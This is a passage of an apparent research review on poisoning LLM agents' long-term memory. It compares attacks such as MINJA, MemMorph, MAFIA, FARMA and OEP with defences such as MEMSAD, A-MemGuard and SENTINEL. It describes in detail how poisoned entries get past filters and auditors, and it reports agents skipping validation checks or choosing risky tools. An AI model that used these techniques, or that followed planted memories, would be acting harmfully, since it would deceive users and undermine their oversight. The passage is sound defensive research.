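Plain false statements are even harder to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added short, ordinary exchanges to an agent's memory that gave wrong answers to questions about the user, such as how many music playlists the user had. The exchanges contained no instructions or trigger phrases. The four-stage content screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but rejected none of the 360 false memories.

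Intrusion researchers could start recording the arguments that their detectors had ignored. Here the screen already had the whole text but lacked the true number of playlists. If an attacker takes genuine notes and changes only the facts, even an excellent reader may find almost no difference between the harmless and poisoned text. To do better, the screen needs information from outside the text.

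The database of normal runs carries over least well to agent experience. Forrest and colleagues' detector could treat anything new as suspicious, because programs soon stopped producing new pairs of system calls. Most of an agent's notes are new sentences, so a screen has to accept entries that merely resemble earlier ones, which makes it easier for an attacker to write a poisoned entry that passes.

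What counts as normal also varies more between agents. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs worked well when trained on AgentDojo. When about half the tools were unfamiliar, detectors that relied on tool names lost their advantage over one that ignored them. This variation may help a defender, because an outsider can predict a private memory store less easily than the behaviour of standard server software. But it also means a screen has to learn from each agent's own history, and a new agent has little history to learn from.

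### Stored, retrieved and obeyed

Wagner and Soto's attacker had already taken over the program and chose every system call. Someone who plants experience controls only some text, and the agent decides what to do with it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the attack into three stages. The memory system has to store the planted meaning, the agent has to retrieve it for a later task, and the retrieved memory has to change what the agent does:

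$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

An attack can fail at any of these stages. Many memory systems rewrite what they store, so an attack that depends on exact wording may not survive. When Gowda sent AgentPoison's entries through Mem0, which uses a language model to rewrite memories, the agent retrieved none of them. With a store that kept the original text, the agent had retrieved them for every query containing the trigger phrase. MINJA's retrieval rate fell from 14% to zero, while InjecMEM's fell only from 7% to 5%.

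Other memories can also weaken the effect of planted ones. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the memory system accepted about 99% of the planted entries, but the attack success rate was close to zero when the agent retrieved only three memories per task and rose when it retrieved more. In another experiment, starting a GPT-4o-mini agent with correct, relevant memories cut the injection success rate from 100% to 25%.

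An agent may retrieve a poisoned memory without acting on it. Gowda gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini five tools and 50 queries. The agent retrieved AgentPoison's entries for 47 queries and took a harmful action in 24 cases. It retrieved MINJA's and InjecMEM's entries for five queries each and never acted on them. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

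An attacker can adapt to these obstacles too. *MemoryDojo* tested agents with five memory systems by planting one text in one tool result and then giving them many ordinary tasks. A language model revised the planted text after practising on the target memory system. This raised attack success by about 2% to 31%, depending on the system. None of the five systems resisted the attack completely.

Persistence works in the attacker's favour, since a stored entry gets another chance with every query. If an agent retrieves a planted entry for 14% of relevant queries and receives five such queries per session, the chance that it retrieves the entry at least once in four sessions is

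$$1-(1-0.14)^{20}\approx 95\%.$$

Gowda calls this the probability of compromise, but that term is too strong because the calculation covers only retrieval. It also assumes that the queries are independent. Still, an attack that looks weak in a single session may be serious over a month.

The defender also has more time. The detector pH had to react while a program was running, and could do little except slow it down. A memory system can hold back a new entry for a day, ask the user about it, or replay an old task with and without it. It can also use a language model to read the entry, though how well this works depends heavily on the model. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Gemma-4-26B correctly located attack text inside documents at least 95% of the time in three sets of tests, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B did so between 34% and 47% of the time.

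GPT-4o-mini did even better as an auditor in Gowda's experiment, identifying every poisoned entry and flagging no harmless ones. But the poisoned entries contained blunt commands, such as orders to ignore safety checks. The 360 false memories contained no commands, so a language model would need some other source of facts to recognise them.

### The best case for an anomaly screen

The defender has one more advantage because a planted entry must be retrieved to affect the agent. An attacker who disguises the entry to evade the screen may also keep the agent from retrieving it. Gowda's MEMSAD, published in May 2026, relies on this. Anomaly screening should therefore work against an adaptive attacker here if it can work against one anywhere.

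The central theorem concerns an entry's embedding $e$, scaled to length 1. Let $q^*$ be the recent query closest to the entry, and let $R(e)=\cos(e,E(q^*))$ be their similarity. Suppose that the anomaly score is $D(e)=g(R(e))$, where $g$ always increases. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla D(e)=g'(R(e))\,\nabla R(e),\qquad g'>0.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, so any small change in the embedding that lowers the anomaly score also lowers the similarity. Gowda also argues the converse, that if the score doesn't always rise with similarity, an attacker can find changes that make the entry both more relevant and less suspicious. In the simplest version of MEMSAD, $D$ and $R$ are the same number, which makes the theorem almost obvious. The theorem is useful because it identifies a feature that the attacker can't freely change.

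Some evidence suggests that the feature is informative. Karunanidhi's false memories gained 0.32 in similarity, a large amount on this scale, because their wording followed the expected questions. However, nobody has tested MEMSAD on them.

The theorem assumes that the embedding function is smooth and gives every text a nonzero embedding, and that the query the attacker wants to exploit is among the recent queries or resembles them. AgentPoison violates the assumption about queries. Its entries have a similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary queries and about 0.78 to queries containing the trigger phrase. A screen that uses only queries without the trigger measures the lower similarity, but the agent uses the higher one when a query contains the trigger.

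The version that Gowda tested also departs from the theorem, because its score averages the closest match with the mean similarity to all recent queries. Gowda claims that lowering this combined score must still lower the closest match, but the proof shows only that the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. An attacker could keep an entry just as close to the target query while moving it away from the others. This would lower the combined score without changing the closest match.

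A further problem is that an entry need not be unusually relevant for the agent to retrieve it. Gowda guarantees detection only when

$$\Delta>2\hat\sigma+\eta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much closer the poisoned entry is to the target query than the closest harmless reference entry, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the harmless scores, and $\eta$ allows for error in the threshold. The agent in these experiments retrieved the five closest entries. A poisoned entry could therefore be slightly *less* similar than the best harmless one and still reach the agent. The theorem guarantees that hiding the entry costs some similarity, but an attacker may have similarity to spare.

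### Synonyms and a watermark

The measured results are weaker than the theorem might suggest:

| | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries MEMSAD detected, ordinary calibration | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Reported evasion after synonym substitution | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Words replaced per entry, on average | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Change in retrieval after substitution | none | none | none |

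MEMSAD raised no false alarms in the main test, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extended to 0.4%. With 10 MINJA entries among 10,000, these rates would produce four real alarms and 0 to 40 false ones. The low false positive rate depends on suitable calibration. When Gowda calibrated the screen on random queries instead of queries from the agent's own field, it flagged about 95% of harmless entries.

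For the synonym attack, Gowda assumed an attacker who knew the screen's threshold and calibration. A program replaced words using a list of more than 60 synonym pairs, choosing the replacements that lowered the anomaly score most while keeping the entry among those the agent would retrieve. The theorem covers only continuous movement, so it does not apply to word replacements, which jump from one embedding to another.

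Gowda explains the result with a bound. If each substitution moves the embedding by at most $\epsilon$, then after $r$ substitutions

$$|R(c')-R(c)|\le r\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |s(c')-s(c)|\le r\epsilon,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the original and altered entries and $s$ is the anomaly score. With 5.1 substitutions and $\epsilon=0.004$, neither number can change by more than about 0.02. This explains why retrieval hardly suffered, but it also means that the anomaly score can hardly have fallen. The threshold was about 0.48, so synonyms could save only entries that scored up to about 0.50.

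Synonym substitution probably doesn't explain most of the reported evasion. At the ordinary setting, MEMSAD had already missed all of AgentPoison's entries, 60% of MINJA's and 80% of InjecMEM's before any substitution. In another comparison in the paper, MEMSAD still detected 80% of MINJA's entries after substitution, but in the table above 80% of them evaded it. Gowda also writes that the condition for guaranteed detection still held for MINJA after substitution, which is hard to reconcile with 80% evasion.

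The synonym attack is therefore weaker evidence against MEMSAD than it first appears, but MEMSAD has a more basic weakness, which is that it misses some unaltered attack entries. Gowda's attacker also only changed a few words in existing attack text. A better test would be to write a harmful note from scratch, aiming for the similarity of an ordinary relevant note.

Gowda reports that a combination of defences detected every entry from all three attacks without a false alarm. The combination rejects an entry if MEMSAD flags it, if it is too similar to 16 fixed probe texts, or if it lacks a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that the defender adds to legitimate entries when storing them. The watermark check alone achieved the same result.

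The combination could not have achieved a perfect score without the watermark. MEMSAD detected 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe texts detected 7%, so together they could catch at most 47%. For InjecMEM, they could catch at most 80%. In an appendix, Gowda nevertheless attributes the perfect result on MINJA to MEMSAD, arguing that MINJA gets around the watermark by having the agent store the entries itself. But if that were true, the combination would miss at least 53% of MINJA's entries. Otherwise, the perfect score depends on the watermark, which marks where entries came from and would work equally well if their text were completely ordinary.

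## Can a poisoned memory entry or tool result pass as an ordinary one?

Many of the poisoned entries in Gowda's tests contained blunt commands, which legitimate entries rarely do. An attacker who expects a filter can leave the commands out. In 2026, several research groups wrote poisoned text without such commands and tested it against filters that a developer might install.

Most of them started from two older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. MINJA makes an agent substitute one item for another. For example, when a doctor asks about one patient, the agent looks up a different one. The attacker sends queries that tell the agent to make the substitution, then repeats each query several times, shortening the instruction each time.

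### Fluent records against three filters

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) attacks an agent's choice of tools. In each scenario, the agent can use a safe tool or a risky one, and both are legitimate. For instance, when a server malfunctions, the agent can read the logs or shut the machine down at once. To make the agent choose the risky tool, the attacker plants three records among 300 harmless ones. One record states a technical fact, one describes a past incident and one sets out a policy, so the agent seems to have three independent reasons for the same choice.

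A language model drafts the records, and the attacker tests them on a local copy of the agent to see which ones change its behaviour. A program then swaps words to bring each record closer to the requests users are likely to make, discards swaps that make the text too clumsy, and tests the results on the local agent again.

When the poisoned records were written directly into a memory managed by Mem0, agents on ten models chose the risky tool in 51% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate. These rates include any risky choices the agents would have made without the poison. In one scenario, the user asks for a check of a website's performance and security, and the "risky" tool is a security scanner, which seems a reasonable choice.

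Zhang and colleagues then put three filters in front of the memory, one at a time, and set each to reject fewer than 5% of harmless records. For comparison, they ran two attacks designed with less regard for how a record reads: GCG, which adds strings found by automated search, and PoisonedRAG, which optimises passages for retrieval.

| Filter | Harmless records rejected | GCG success | PoisonedRAG success | MemMorph success |
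|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency filter (GPT-2) | 4.7% | 12.4% | 38.6% | 65.8% |
| Trained classifier (DistilBERT) | 3.9% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% |
| Language-model auditor (GPT-4o-mini) | 4.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 54.9% |

Without a filter, MemMorph's success rate was 78.6%.

A fluency filter measures how badly a small language model predicts the words of a text. Strings produced by automated search often look garbled and score poorly. To pass the filter, MemMorph's attacker rejects any word swap that makes a record more relevant but harder to read. The attack measured readability with GPT-2, the same model the filter used, so this was close to a test with an attacker who knows the filter. The filter reduced the attack's success by 12.8 points.

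The classifier learned to recognise harmful prompts from a standard list of categories, and its training data included none of the three attacks. Advice about which server tool to use doesn't resemble a harmful prompt, so the attacker had to sacrifice almost nothing to get past the classifier, which reduced attack success by only 8.8 points.

The auditor did best, cutting the rate of risky tool choices by 23.7 percentage points, but the agent still chose the risky tool in over half the tasks. The auditor's instructions asked about language that steers the assistant towards a particular tool, which MemMorph's policy record contains. One surviving record may be enough to steer the agent's choice, and the agent retrieved at least one planted record in 72% of tasks, compared with 94% without a filter. If all the risky choices came from those tasks, the agent chose the risky tool in about 76%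 of them with the auditor and 84% without it.

A current model might catch more than GPT-4o-mini did. But the attacker never tested records against the auditor. Adding the auditor's verdict to the search would be easy, because the search already tests each record on a local agent.

The attack's success rate also fell as memory grew, to 43% when the store reached 2,000 harmless records. On one benchmark, three records of the same kind, such as three incident reports, succeeded in 59% of tasks, compared with 79% for the mixture.

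*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger phrase designed to survive the kind of rewriting that stopped AgentPoison in Gowda's test with Mem0. A search program makes the trigger look like a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged. GPT-4 then writes a sentence linking the trigger to the malicious content, so that the memory system is more likely to keep the two together. The attack succeeded 95% of the time in the best case, and Wang and colleagues report that it remained effective against fluency filters and paraphrasing. However, the attacker has to get the trigger into a later request, perhaps by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise.

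### Short statements of fact

MemMorph's records still give advice, but the attack in *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not. MINJA tells the agent to substitute one item for another. MAFIA has the same aim, but it adds a few words to an ordinary question, stating as a fact about the database that the first item corresponds to the second. The agent draws its own conclusion, answers accordingly and stores the answer as a past success.

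The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. Before planting anything, the attacker sends 300 questions that get the agent to reveal some of the past questions it has retrieved. The revealed questions show what other users tend to ask. A program groups them by similarity and picks representative ones to carry the poison. The same 300 questions are used for nine targets and cost about $1.50 in total.

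Chen and colleagues ran all the agents on GPT-5.4-mini. The same model checked each query for signs of manipulation before the agent could store the result.

| Task | Harmless records in memory | Attack queries per target | Flagged, MINJA | Flagged, MAFIA | Success after audit, MINJA | Success after audit, MAFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up patients | 5,842 | 90 | 68.4% | 0% | 8.4% | 75.2% |
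| Looking up drugs | 5,842 | 30 | 83.3% | 7.4% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Online shopping | 2,000 | 30 | 83.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Choosing an AI model to use in code | 2,000 | 30 | 71.9% | 0% | 14.8% | 63.0% |

MINJA's 83.3% is five in six, and in the drug and shopping tests MINJA sends each query in six versions. The auditor probably caught the five versions that still contained an instruction and passed only the last, which no longer contained one. The records that passed had no effect on the agent.

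MAFIA's attacker seems to have given up very little to get past the auditor. In a test on one pair of patients, records with the short factual remark were among the agent's top four results for 90% of queries. The figure fell to 69% when Chen and colleagues replaced the remark with a command of the same length, and to 33% when they used MINJA's full instruction. The remark hides the attack and also leaves the question closer to what later users will ask. MEMSAD, which looks for entries that are too relevant, might do better against such records, but this experiment did not include it.

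The remark does make the text slightly odd. A fluency filter flagged 43% of MAFIA's records, compared with 21% of MINJA's and 20% of harmless ones. Other detectors caught more only by rejecting most harmless records too. GuardReasoner-8B, a model trained to judge whether text is safe, flagged 89% of MAFIA's records and 80% of harmless ones.

MAFIA failed in two cases. When the agent searched its memory by counting the letters that differ between two texts, poisoned records hardly ever reached the top four results, because the added remark made them longer. When the attacker's 300 questions came from a shopping site and the agent worked with patient records, retrieval of poisoned records fell to 1%. Neither case offers much of a defence, because few designers would choose a search method that ignores meaning, and an attacker normally knows what the agent is for.

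### An auditor that knows what to look for

Chen and colleagues gave an auditor a prompt that nearly described the attack, which should work better than asking it to look for manipulation in general. The prompt asked whether a query suggested that one patient's data was under another patient. On one pair of patients, the auditor flagged 68% of MINJA's queries and 3% of MAFIA's.

They then built two auditors specifically for MAFIA. One was a pattern rule for the published form of the remark, and the other was a language model that had been shown examples of it. To test both, they rewrote the remark in seven ways and collected 24 legitimate records noting that a hospital had merged two patient files.

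| Auditor | Published form flagged | Seven rewrites flagged | Legitimate merges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| General language-model auditor | 0% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Language model shown examples | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third auditor caught every attack but also rejected every honest merge. The general auditor was stricter with the honest records than with the attacks. As with Karunanidhi's false memories, a stronger language model probably wouldn't solve this, because only the hospital's own system shows whether the merge took place.

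Twenty-four merge records are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely. Such records may be rare, and a hospital could require a person to approve each one. That rule would be sensible for merge records, but the same attack also swaps drugs, shopping brands and software, and each of these would need its own rule.

### Letting the records check each other

A defender who can't judge a record alone can compare it with others. A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this when the agent retrieves several records for a task. A language model works out the reasoning each record would lead to, and A-MemGuard flags any record whose reasoning conflicts with the rest or looks unsafe. A single bad record planted among several good ones will therefore be flagged. A-MemGuard also saves what it catches as lessons for later tasks.

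The vote includes only the records the agent retrieves, usually a handful, so an attacker doesn't need a majority of the whole store. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe A-MemGuard as effective against attacks that plant few records, such as MemoryGraft, and they designed FARMA to plant more.

FARMA's forged records resemble the note about upstream tests. In the main experiment, an agent has to validate patient data before adding it to a hospital database. The attacker plants three records stating that another system has already validated the data, then adds ten more. Each of the ten cites the earlier records as established practice and gives a higher count of past cases. None contains an instruction to skip anything. The attacker needs write access to the memory and labels every record as the agent's own verified work.

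Karamchandani and colleagues ran each test 50 times and counted a success only if the agent behaved carefully with an empty memory and carelessly after the attack. On the hospital task, FARMA succeeded every time on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the version of A-MemGuard that uses simple rules nor the one that uses a language model made any difference.

The attack succeeded less often on two other tasks, both with GPT-4o-mini. A question-answering agent skipped its checks in 52% of trials, and in 46% with the rule-based A-MemGuard. A shopping agent bought without comparing products in 48% of trials, and in 38% with A-MemGuard. These agents had other evidence to use, such as three product listings, while the hospital agent had only its memory.

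The hospital result may make consensus checks look weaker than they are. The comparison run started from an empty memory, and Karamchandani and colleagues don't mention any harmless records in the poisoned run. If there were none, the forged records had a majority from the start and the ten extra ones were unnecessary. All three models are also old by now.

MAFIA tested A-MemGuard under conditions harder for the attacker, using A-MemGuard's official code, GPT-5.4-mini and the store of 5,842 harmless patient records. Across nine pairs of patients, A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved and 41% to 48% of the harmless ones.

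For one pair, the agent's four results contained 2.63 poisoned records on average, so poisoned records were usually the majority even though they made up less than 2% of the store. A-MemGuard flagged 81% of the poisoned records and 44% of the harmless ones. Dropping everything it flagged would leave about 0.5 poisoned and 0.8 harmless records per query. The poisoned share would fall from 66% to about 40%, but the agent would have about 1.3 records to work with instead of four. Chen and colleagues did not measure what the agent would then do.

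A-MemGuard still caught most of the poison when it was in the majority, so FARMA's explanation that forged records succeed by outnumbering the rest can't be complete. Records that point to the wrong patient may look inconsistent with the query, whatever the other records contain, while a claim that somebody has already validated the data conflicts with nothing. The false positive rate may be lower in normal use, since all the harmless records in this test appeared in searches of a poisoned memory.

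### A detector for forged reasoning

To outvote other records, FARMA's attacker needs 13 forged records, which are written from a small set of templates. Ten of them go into two parts of the memory. The forged records also make claims about past cases, and a defender can count these claims. Karamchandani and colleagues built a defence, SENTINEL, based on these signs of forgery.

SENTINEL has five layers, but only the last one, which they call the Reasoning Guard, mattered against FARMA. Without it the attack succeeded every time on the hospital task, and with it alone the attack never did. The Reasoning Guard gives each record five scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether

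- a record of the agent's own reasoning comes from an outside source,
- it cites more past cases than the memory contains,
- it uses many stock phrases typical of forged logs,
- it claims an implausibly perfect history over many cases, and
- it opens in a typical way.

The record's overall score is the average,

$$F=\tfrac{1}{5}(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5),$$

and SENTINEL rejects the record if $F>0.5$.

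SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to zero on the hospital and shopping tasks and to 6% on question answering. It rejected none of 326 harmless records, 26 written by the researchers and 300 collected from the same three agents. Its true false-alarm rate on records like these is therefore probably below 1%.

The margin is smaller than those results suggest. In the researchers' example, one of the first three forged records sets off only the last three scores. The phrase score is 0.75 for four or five matching phrases and 0.5 for three. If the other two scores are both 1, a record with four matches gets 0.55 and SENTINEL rejects it. With three, it gets exactly 0.5 and passes, so an attacker might need to change only one phrase.

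The list of phrases also came from FARMA's own templates, so the main test measured how well SENTINEL recognises text it was built to recognise. Karamchandani and colleagues also tried a paraphrased attack by someone who knew SENTINEL's patterns. They report, without giving figures, that the Reasoning Guard then gave no significant protection, and they leave testing against a fully informed attacker to future work. SENTINEL can therefore filter out copies of a known attack in under a millisecond per record, but an attacker who has read the paper can get past it by rewording.

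### Poison that arrives by email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants from outside by sending them poisoned emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The assistant stores the address and later sends the attacker a message meant for that colleague.

The tests covered 16 scenarios, run five times each on five memory systems. The assistants ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They stored the planted content in about 98% of trials, and the attack changed their later behavior in about 60% on average. ExpeL, which keeps records of successful actions instead of facts, was the least affected, with rates between 28% and 63%.

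Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one using commands and the other using false facts or polite requests, and tested both on two prompt injection detectors. DataFilter caught none of the attacks. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the attacks in the second style. It tended to flag an authoritative tone, which an attacker can easily change.

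Polite wording worked much less often when the attacker wanted an assistant to exceed its normal limits, for example by sending emails without the user's review. The assistants tended to treat the polite version as an optional suggestion. But it worked better than commands for leaking sensitive information. A filter that forces attackers to be polite may therefore protect a firm rule, such as requiring review before sending emails, better than it protects a fact such as an address.

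Torres and colleagues sent the assistants an openly malicious instruction, a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, and nearly all of them ignored it even without a filter. The exceptions were MemoryOS, where the injection worked in 1% to 22% of trials, and ExpeL, where it worked in 92%. ExpeL was the most resistant to false facts but the most likely to follow injected commands, so testing it with only one kind of attack would have been misleading.

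Their own defence, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to score each candidate memory. The strictest version works through a seven-point checklist that includes possible harm, the sender, contradictions with other memories, and whether the text gives instructions. It rejects any memory that scores badly enough for harm and combines the other scores. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. At retrieval, another check can remove instructions and unverifiable claims from outsiders.

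With the checklist alone, the average share of poisoned memories that got through fell to 15% on three of the models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, 77% still got through. With the retrieval check added, overall attack success fell below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama. The assistants' answers became only slightly less accurate.

This is the best result of any content screen discussed here against poison written in ordinary language, but the attackers did not know about AM-Sentry. Some of the protection comes from the sender's identity. The checklist gives a colleague a trust score of 0.8 and an unknown outsider zero, so an attacker who took over a colleague's account would have a considerable advantage.

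### One tool result and many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, the effects of one poisoned tool result varied widely across the five memory systems. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences of similar tasks, for both the original planted text and the version that a language model improved.

| Memory system | Obeyed at once, original | Obeyed at once, improved | Later tasks affected, original | Later tasks affected, improved |
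|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25% | 19% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 24% | 26% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 23% | 25% | 20% | 30% |

In three of the five systems, the improved text made the agent less likely to misbehave when it first read the tool result but more likely to misbehave afterwards. A monitor that judged the tool result by the agent's immediate reaction would therefore have had less to detect. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the text immediately in only 4% of runs, but the attack affected 9% of later tasks.

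Four of the systems already stored the original text nearly every time, so more frequent storage explains little of the improved text's success. The exception was Mem0, which extracts individual facts from each session. It kept some form of the original poison in 61% of runs and of the improved version in 77%. When the agent in Letta retrieved the poison for a task, it acted on the original text in 24% of cases and on the improved text in 64%.

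Poison also spread to new entries. When an agent follows a planted instruction, it may store a record of having done so, which spreads the instruction to later tasks. In A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved the improved poison retrieved at least one of these later copies. The copies come from the agent's own work, so a filter on tool results does not check them. They could also give the attacker a majority in a consensus check without the repeated writing that FARMA requires.

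The attack was much weaker when an agent's memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. The improved poison then affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks, which this time came from four different areas of work. Letta stored the poison in 96% of runs, but the agent rarely retrieved it and never acted on it. In Memora, the attack still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, because each run contained many tasks.

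*MemoryDojo* tests no defences, and its planted text did not have to look ordinary. Its figures describe what happens when there is no filter or after poison gets past one.

### Invented records that report a success

Attackers can also leave the rule out of the poisoned records and let the agent infer it. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents short histories of past cases to turn into a policy. In one scenario, a support desk has to decide whether to merge two customers' tickets. The genuine records show the desk keeping tickets separate when the accounts don't match. The attacker replaces three of the four records with invented ones in which the desk merged unrelated tickets and everything went well.

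In a second test the researchers wrote the false policy straight into memory. In three more tests they used only genuine records and changed their context, selection or order. The attack success rate covers only questions that the agent answered correctly both without any memory and with a clean memory, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes.

Pan and colleagues then tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using multiple-choice questions:

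| Defence | Success with a false policy | Success with invented records | Average over all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 58.8% |
| Memory sanitisation | 31.7% | 66.2% | 58.5% |
| Language-model judge | 30.7% | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

The keyword filter had no effect, and the language-model judge had hardly any. Each invented record reads like an ordinary case with a good outcome, and the agent had no information about where any record came from. A-MemGuard did best on average, but nearly all of its advantage came from the test that reordered genuine records, where it cut attack success from 57% to 21%. It helped by only about two points against invented records and had no effect against a false policy.

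With invented records, results differed far more between models than between defences. In the multiple-choice tests, these records changed 19% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers and 79% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's, though the comparison is rough because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Claude was less resistant when it had to answer in its own words, following a directly written false policy in 58% of questions, compared with 20% in multiple choice.

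## Can correct, ordinary-looking trajectories teach an agent a harmful rule?

A check against the support desk's own logs would have exposed the invented records. But an attacker can also mislead an agent with records of real events. Suppose the coding agent has merged three updates to copied library code without running the test suite, and the upstream project had tested each change. The trajectories are accurate and the merges were sound. But if the agent consolidates them into a skill that doesn't require upstream testing, it will later merge an update that nobody has tested.

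A screen that reads these trajectories one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the error arises only when the agent generalises from them. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, set out what an attacker needs from a record of this kind. Let $t_e$ be an unusual task and $s_e$ a solution that uses an odd method $m_e$. The attacker wants

$$O(t_e,s_e)=\text{True}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\,[S(t,m_e)]<\epsilon,$$

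where $O$ checks whether the solution is right, $D$ is the range of ordinary tasks, $S(t,m_e)$ is 1 if the method works on task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. In words, the method works here and almost nowhere else. A screen can check the solution by reading the record, but whether the method works elsewhere depends on tasks that the record doesn't contain. And if the attacker uses only genuine trajectories, honest users could have contributed the same ones, so a screen that rejects the poison has to reject their copies too.

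### Lessons that lose their conditions

Agents can learn harmful rules from correct trajectories even without an attacker. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes tests on agents that repeatedly rewrite their past trajectories into shorter notes. Every trajectory either came from a problem the agent had already solved or included a correct solution. The notes helped at first, but performance later declined, in some cases below that of the same agents with no memory. One cause was that the rewriting dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the agents used it on similar tasks where it did harm.

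*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that agents that learn by reflection rely on their own judgement when they store a lesson, with no separate check that it is true. An attacker can exploit this existing flaw and only has to make one particular overgeneralisation more likely than the others.

### Correct answers and imagined disasters

Wang and colleagues taught an agent a harmful rule through planted cases, each describing a task, a solution and the terrible consequence of choosing the wrong approach. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the agent's memory. They submit ten cases in conversation and never state the rule. The usual method ends badly in eight of the cases, and the unusual method succeeds in the other two. The agent reflects on the cases and writes a general lesson for later tasks.

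In the medical version, patients come to harm because somebody overlooked the more dangerous explanation of their symptoms. The agent concluded that it should always prioritise the diagnosis with the worst consequences. It later diagnosed a traveller with a fever, a rash and painful joints. It recognised that both chikungunya and dengue fitted, and chose dengue because dengue is more often fatal. The correct answer was chikungunya. In the travel version, storms ruin trips that the agent booked without checking the forecast. The agent then began to check the weather before every booking, including a flight to an indoor business meeting.

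Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tasks that require tools. For maths and medicine, the attack success rate is the share of questions that the agent got wrong after the attack but would otherwise have got right. For tools, it is the share of tasks that took extra steps. They also removed parts of the planted cases to see which part mattered. These are the results with GPT-4o:

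| Content of the planted cases | Maths | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 8.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Task and solution | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Task, solution and imagined consequence | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

The agent seldom learned the intended lesson from a correct solution alone. Most of the effect came from the imagined consequence, which is the least ordinary part of the record. A defender could look for stories of catastrophe, but real incident reports contain them too. The experimental setup also helped the attacker somewhat, because the reflection instructions cast the agent as a safety analyst reading incident records and asked it for the most important principle.

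The figure for tools measures wasted steps more than danger. The agent took 2.9 steps per task instead of 1.2 but still completed 87% of tasks, down from 98%. The loss in maths was far more serious. OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4, solved 29% of problems, down from 99%.

A language-model auditor helped less against OEP than against older attacks. Its instructions covered malicious commands, faulty reasoning and edge-case rules disguised as general principles, the last of which closely describes OEP. On the maths problems, it reduced OEP's success rate from 59% to 40% and MINJA's from 69% to just under 15%. It held AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and a direct prompt injection below 6%. A stricter auditor might have caught more of OEP, but Wang and colleagues give no false positive rate, so it is unclear how much harmless experience it would also have rejected.

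At least one planted case was not strictly correct. This published medical case describes clear signs of ulcerative colitis, gives Crohn's disease as the solution, and then labels that answer a fatal mistake. The record ends with the right diagnosis, but it is not a good example of a correct solution that fails to transfer.

### Ordinary cases weaken the lesson

OEP works poorly when the agent reflects on ordinary cases at the same time. Let $\alpha$ be the share of planted cases in the batch. The apparent success rate of the odd method within the batch is then

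$$\hat J=\alpha\,\hat J_{\text{planted}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat J_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

If the method works on every planted case and a tenth of the ordinary ones, its success rate appears to be 19% when a tenth of the batch is planted, 55% when half is, and 100% when all of it is. Wang and colleagues measured the same pattern, finding that a low share of planted cases had little effect and that success rose steeply as the share approached 100%.

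The attack is limited when an agent serves many users and reflects on all their sessions together, because ten planted cases would be mixed with a great many others. The attacker has a better chance of filling a whole batch if the agent reflects after every few conversations.

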